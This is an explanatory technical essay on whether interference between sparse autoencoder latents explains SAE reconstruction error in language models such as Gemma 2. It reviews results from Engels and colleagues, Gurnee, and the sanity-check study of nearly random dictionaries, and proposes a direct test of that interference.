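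They checked the method by adding random noise to an SAE's output. The estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the amount of noise added. But the noise was independent of the activation, so a linear map could not have predicted it. Interference depends on which features are in the activation, so this check doesn't show that the method would detect interference.

The length of the error offers some indirect evidence. If an error is a sum of nearly perpendicular missing features, its squared length is roughly the sum of their squared values, which a linear probe can approximate. Interference adds a term for every pair of active features, which makes the squared length harder for a linear probe to predict. Engels and colleagues found that linear probes predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error less well than that of the linear error. This result is consistent with interference,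 but structure that is not a sparse sum could have the same effect.

Missing features can also look nonlinear when directions overlap. Suppose there are many more features than dimensions and their directions are random. If missing features account for a share s of the activation's variance, the best linear prediction of their contribution is s times the activation. That prediction explains a share s of their variance, leaving s(1 − s) of the total variance unexplained. With half the variance missing, 25% of the total would count as nonlinear error, even if the encoder introduced no error.

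Engels and colleagues observed this pattern in a test with 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. They simulated the SAE by removing some of the features, without adding noise. The variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear map together followed a parabola, with its lowest point when they removed an intermediate number of features. They took this as a sign that random vectors are a poor model of language-model activations, but overlap between the missing features and the others is enough to explain the parabola.

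Under the same assumptions, an SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained should have only 20% of its error predictable. Engels and colleagues put the predictable share in real SAEs at about half. This suggests that either the missing features lie mostly in directions the learned latents don't use, or the encoder makes systematic linear errors. Neither explanation fits a picture in which many nearly random directions fill the whole space.

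### A better encoder for the same dictionary

Replacing the encoder while keeping the dictionary fixed tests for interference more directly. Engels and colleagues did this for SAEs in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm that searches for a good sparse code for each activation. On each input, gradient pursuit used as many latents as the original encoder had. It lowered total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

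They suggest that pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Pursuit would also correct interference that changes the values of active latents. The small improvement suggests that encoder mistakes account for only a small part of the error. It is also evidence against interference as the main source of nonlinear error, because if it were, a better encoder should reduce nonlinear error too.

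The result doesn't set an upper limit on interference, though. Overlap can also cause a greedy algorithm to select a wrong latent early. The dictionary was also trained with the original encoder and may have adapted to its errors, so training a dictionary with a more powerful encoder from the start could reduce the error further. Introduced error also includes wrong dictionary directions, which a better encoder can't correct.

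### The number of active latents

If interference causes the error, the error should grow with the number of active features. Suppose k features with random directions are each active at strength 1 in m dimensions, and an encoder selects the right latents but estimates each one's strength by projecting the activation onto its direction. Each estimate has an error of about √(k/m). The squared errors add up to about k²/m, and the activation's squared length is about k, so the unexplained share is about k/m. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, that is 2.6% with 60 active latents and 6.9% with 160.

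These shares are large enough to matter, given that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an average of 160 active latents left 14.8% of the variance unexplained in experiments by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, discussed below. A trained encoder can reduce the interference below the simple estimate, but it can also add to the error by selecting the wrong latents.

The prediction concerns different inputs to the same SAE. Comparing SAEs with different numbers of active latents can't test it, because an SAE allowed more active latents has more ways to fit each activation. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error falls as the allowed number rises. The dictionary also changes with this number. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs learn incorrect features when their number of active latents is wrong. It studies this problem in toy models, including one that represents 50 features in 40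 dimensions.

For SAEs with 131,000 latents in Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues tested how well the number of active latents predicts the length of the error. The number of active latents, the identity of the token and the length of the activation each predicted it much less accurately than the full activation did. This doesn't rule out that the error grows with the number of active latents, because that number is a single value and the full activation has thousands of coordinates. A fairer test would measure how the error changes with the number of active latents among activations of similar length.

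They also found that small and large SAEs have trouble with the same tokens. Interference would produce this pattern in texts with many active features, but texts about subjects that are rare in the training data would produce it too. Correlated features also complicate the prediction, because with the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues describe, adding an active feature that usually accompanies the others might improve the reconstruction rather than worsen it.

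### The direction of the error

If the error is interference, a latent that overlaps with several active latents should also read too high or too low by an amount that follows from their values and overlaps, and the error should lie along that latent's direction. Neither Engels and colleagues nor the other studies described here tested this.

The closest result is that the SAE's output predicted 50% of the variance in the nonlinear error. If interference causes this error, knowing which latents are active should help predict it. But Engels and colleagues warn that the 50% may be misleading, because nonlinear error is defined as what remains of the activation after subtracting the SAE's output and the linear prediction. The outputs of SAEs at earlier points in the model, which are not part of this definition, predicted only 4–14%.

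### Errors that change the model's output

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing a residual stream activation in GPT-2 Small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Correcting the length of the reconstruction did not remove the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological and had no explanation for them.

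Interference could be one reason that SAE errors affect the model more than random steps do, because it produces errors along dictionary directions, and the model may be more sensitive to those than to random directions. But a random direction is a weak baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* repeated the comparison with steps along the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is also a combination of feature directions. Against this baseline, the effect of SAE errors was generally close to that of the steps, and nearly equal in layer 6. How close they were varied between layers, and the paper does not explain why.

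The better baseline removes most of the anomaly but does not identify the cause of the errors. Like interference, an error made up of missing features would lie along feature directions and affect the model in a similar way. Distinguishing the two would require calculating the interference from the latents' values and overlaps, then comparing its effect with that of an equally long piece of the remaining error.

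How much an error matters also depends on how the SAE was trained. The same paper tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Moving an activation in the direction of such an SAE's error hardly changed the model's predictions at first, then changed them sharply. End-to-end SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors even though the output stays almost the same, so the size of an SAE's error is a poor measure of how much it affects the output.

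If later layers filter out interference, error due to interference should raise the model's loss less than its size would suggest. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. So either the nonlinear error is mostly something other than interference, or later layers don't filter it well.

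### Dictionaries that are nearly random

All of these comparisons depend on the assumption that latents are reasonable stand-ins for features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first on artificial data and then on language models.

The artificial activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 random feature directions, with 20 features active on average. Korznikov and colleagues gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps the same number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%,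 while one of the other types recovered three of the 3,200.

Interference is severe in this set-up. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the reading for an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.45, while a typical true value is 1. Even with a perfect dictionary, an encoder that read each feature along its own direction and kept the 20 highest readings would be right about only seven of them. TopK's success shows that an SAE can still learn the correct directions from such data, at least when no feature is rare.

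On Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with SAEs whose dictionary directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The table gives results for SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active on average. "Probing" is the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single latent, and "editing" measures whether changing latents alters one fact without altering others.

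| Dictionary | Unexplained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 14.8% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 with the random start | 21.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 26.6% | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 30.9% | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed at uniformly random directions | 57.0% | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The nearly random latents were also almost as easy to describe in words as the trained ones, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on such tests don't show that an SAE has found a model's features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

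The restricted SAEs' scores do not fully match those of the fully trained SAEs. Across one layer of Llama 3 8B and two layers of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

A latent whose direction must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restricted latent can align strongly with a real feature. Its encoder weights are unrestricted, so it can also learn to respond to that feature reliably.

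The fixed random dictionary's directions overlap about as little as possible, since no set of 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions could have a mean squared overlap more than about 3% lower. Yet it leaves nearly four times as much variance unexplained as the trained dictionary. The size of an SAE's error therefore depends far more on how well the dictionary fits the activations than on how much its latents overlap.

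### Measuring the interference directly

An SAE's own reconstruction could serve as a test input with a known answer. It is a sum of dictionary directions with known values, plus a known constant, so it contains no features missing from the dictionary and no structure the SAE can't represent. Passing it through the SAE again would show how much error the encoder makes by itself. Engels and colleagues have used reconstructions as inputs, but to study the effects of added noise and removed latents.

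For each latent, an experimenter could calculate the expected interference using the values of the other active latents and how much their dictionary directions overlap with this latent's encoder weights. If interference causes the error in the second pass, the calculated interference should predict that error's size and direction, the error should grow with the number of active latents, and gradient pursuit should remove much of it. The size of the second-pass error relative to the original error would give a first estimate of how much interference contributes.

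The experimenter should repeat the test on a nearly random dictionary. Its latents would also interfere with one another, even though their directions depend more on their random initialization than on the model. Interference between a trained SAE's latents is evidence about the model only if those latents correspond to the model's features.
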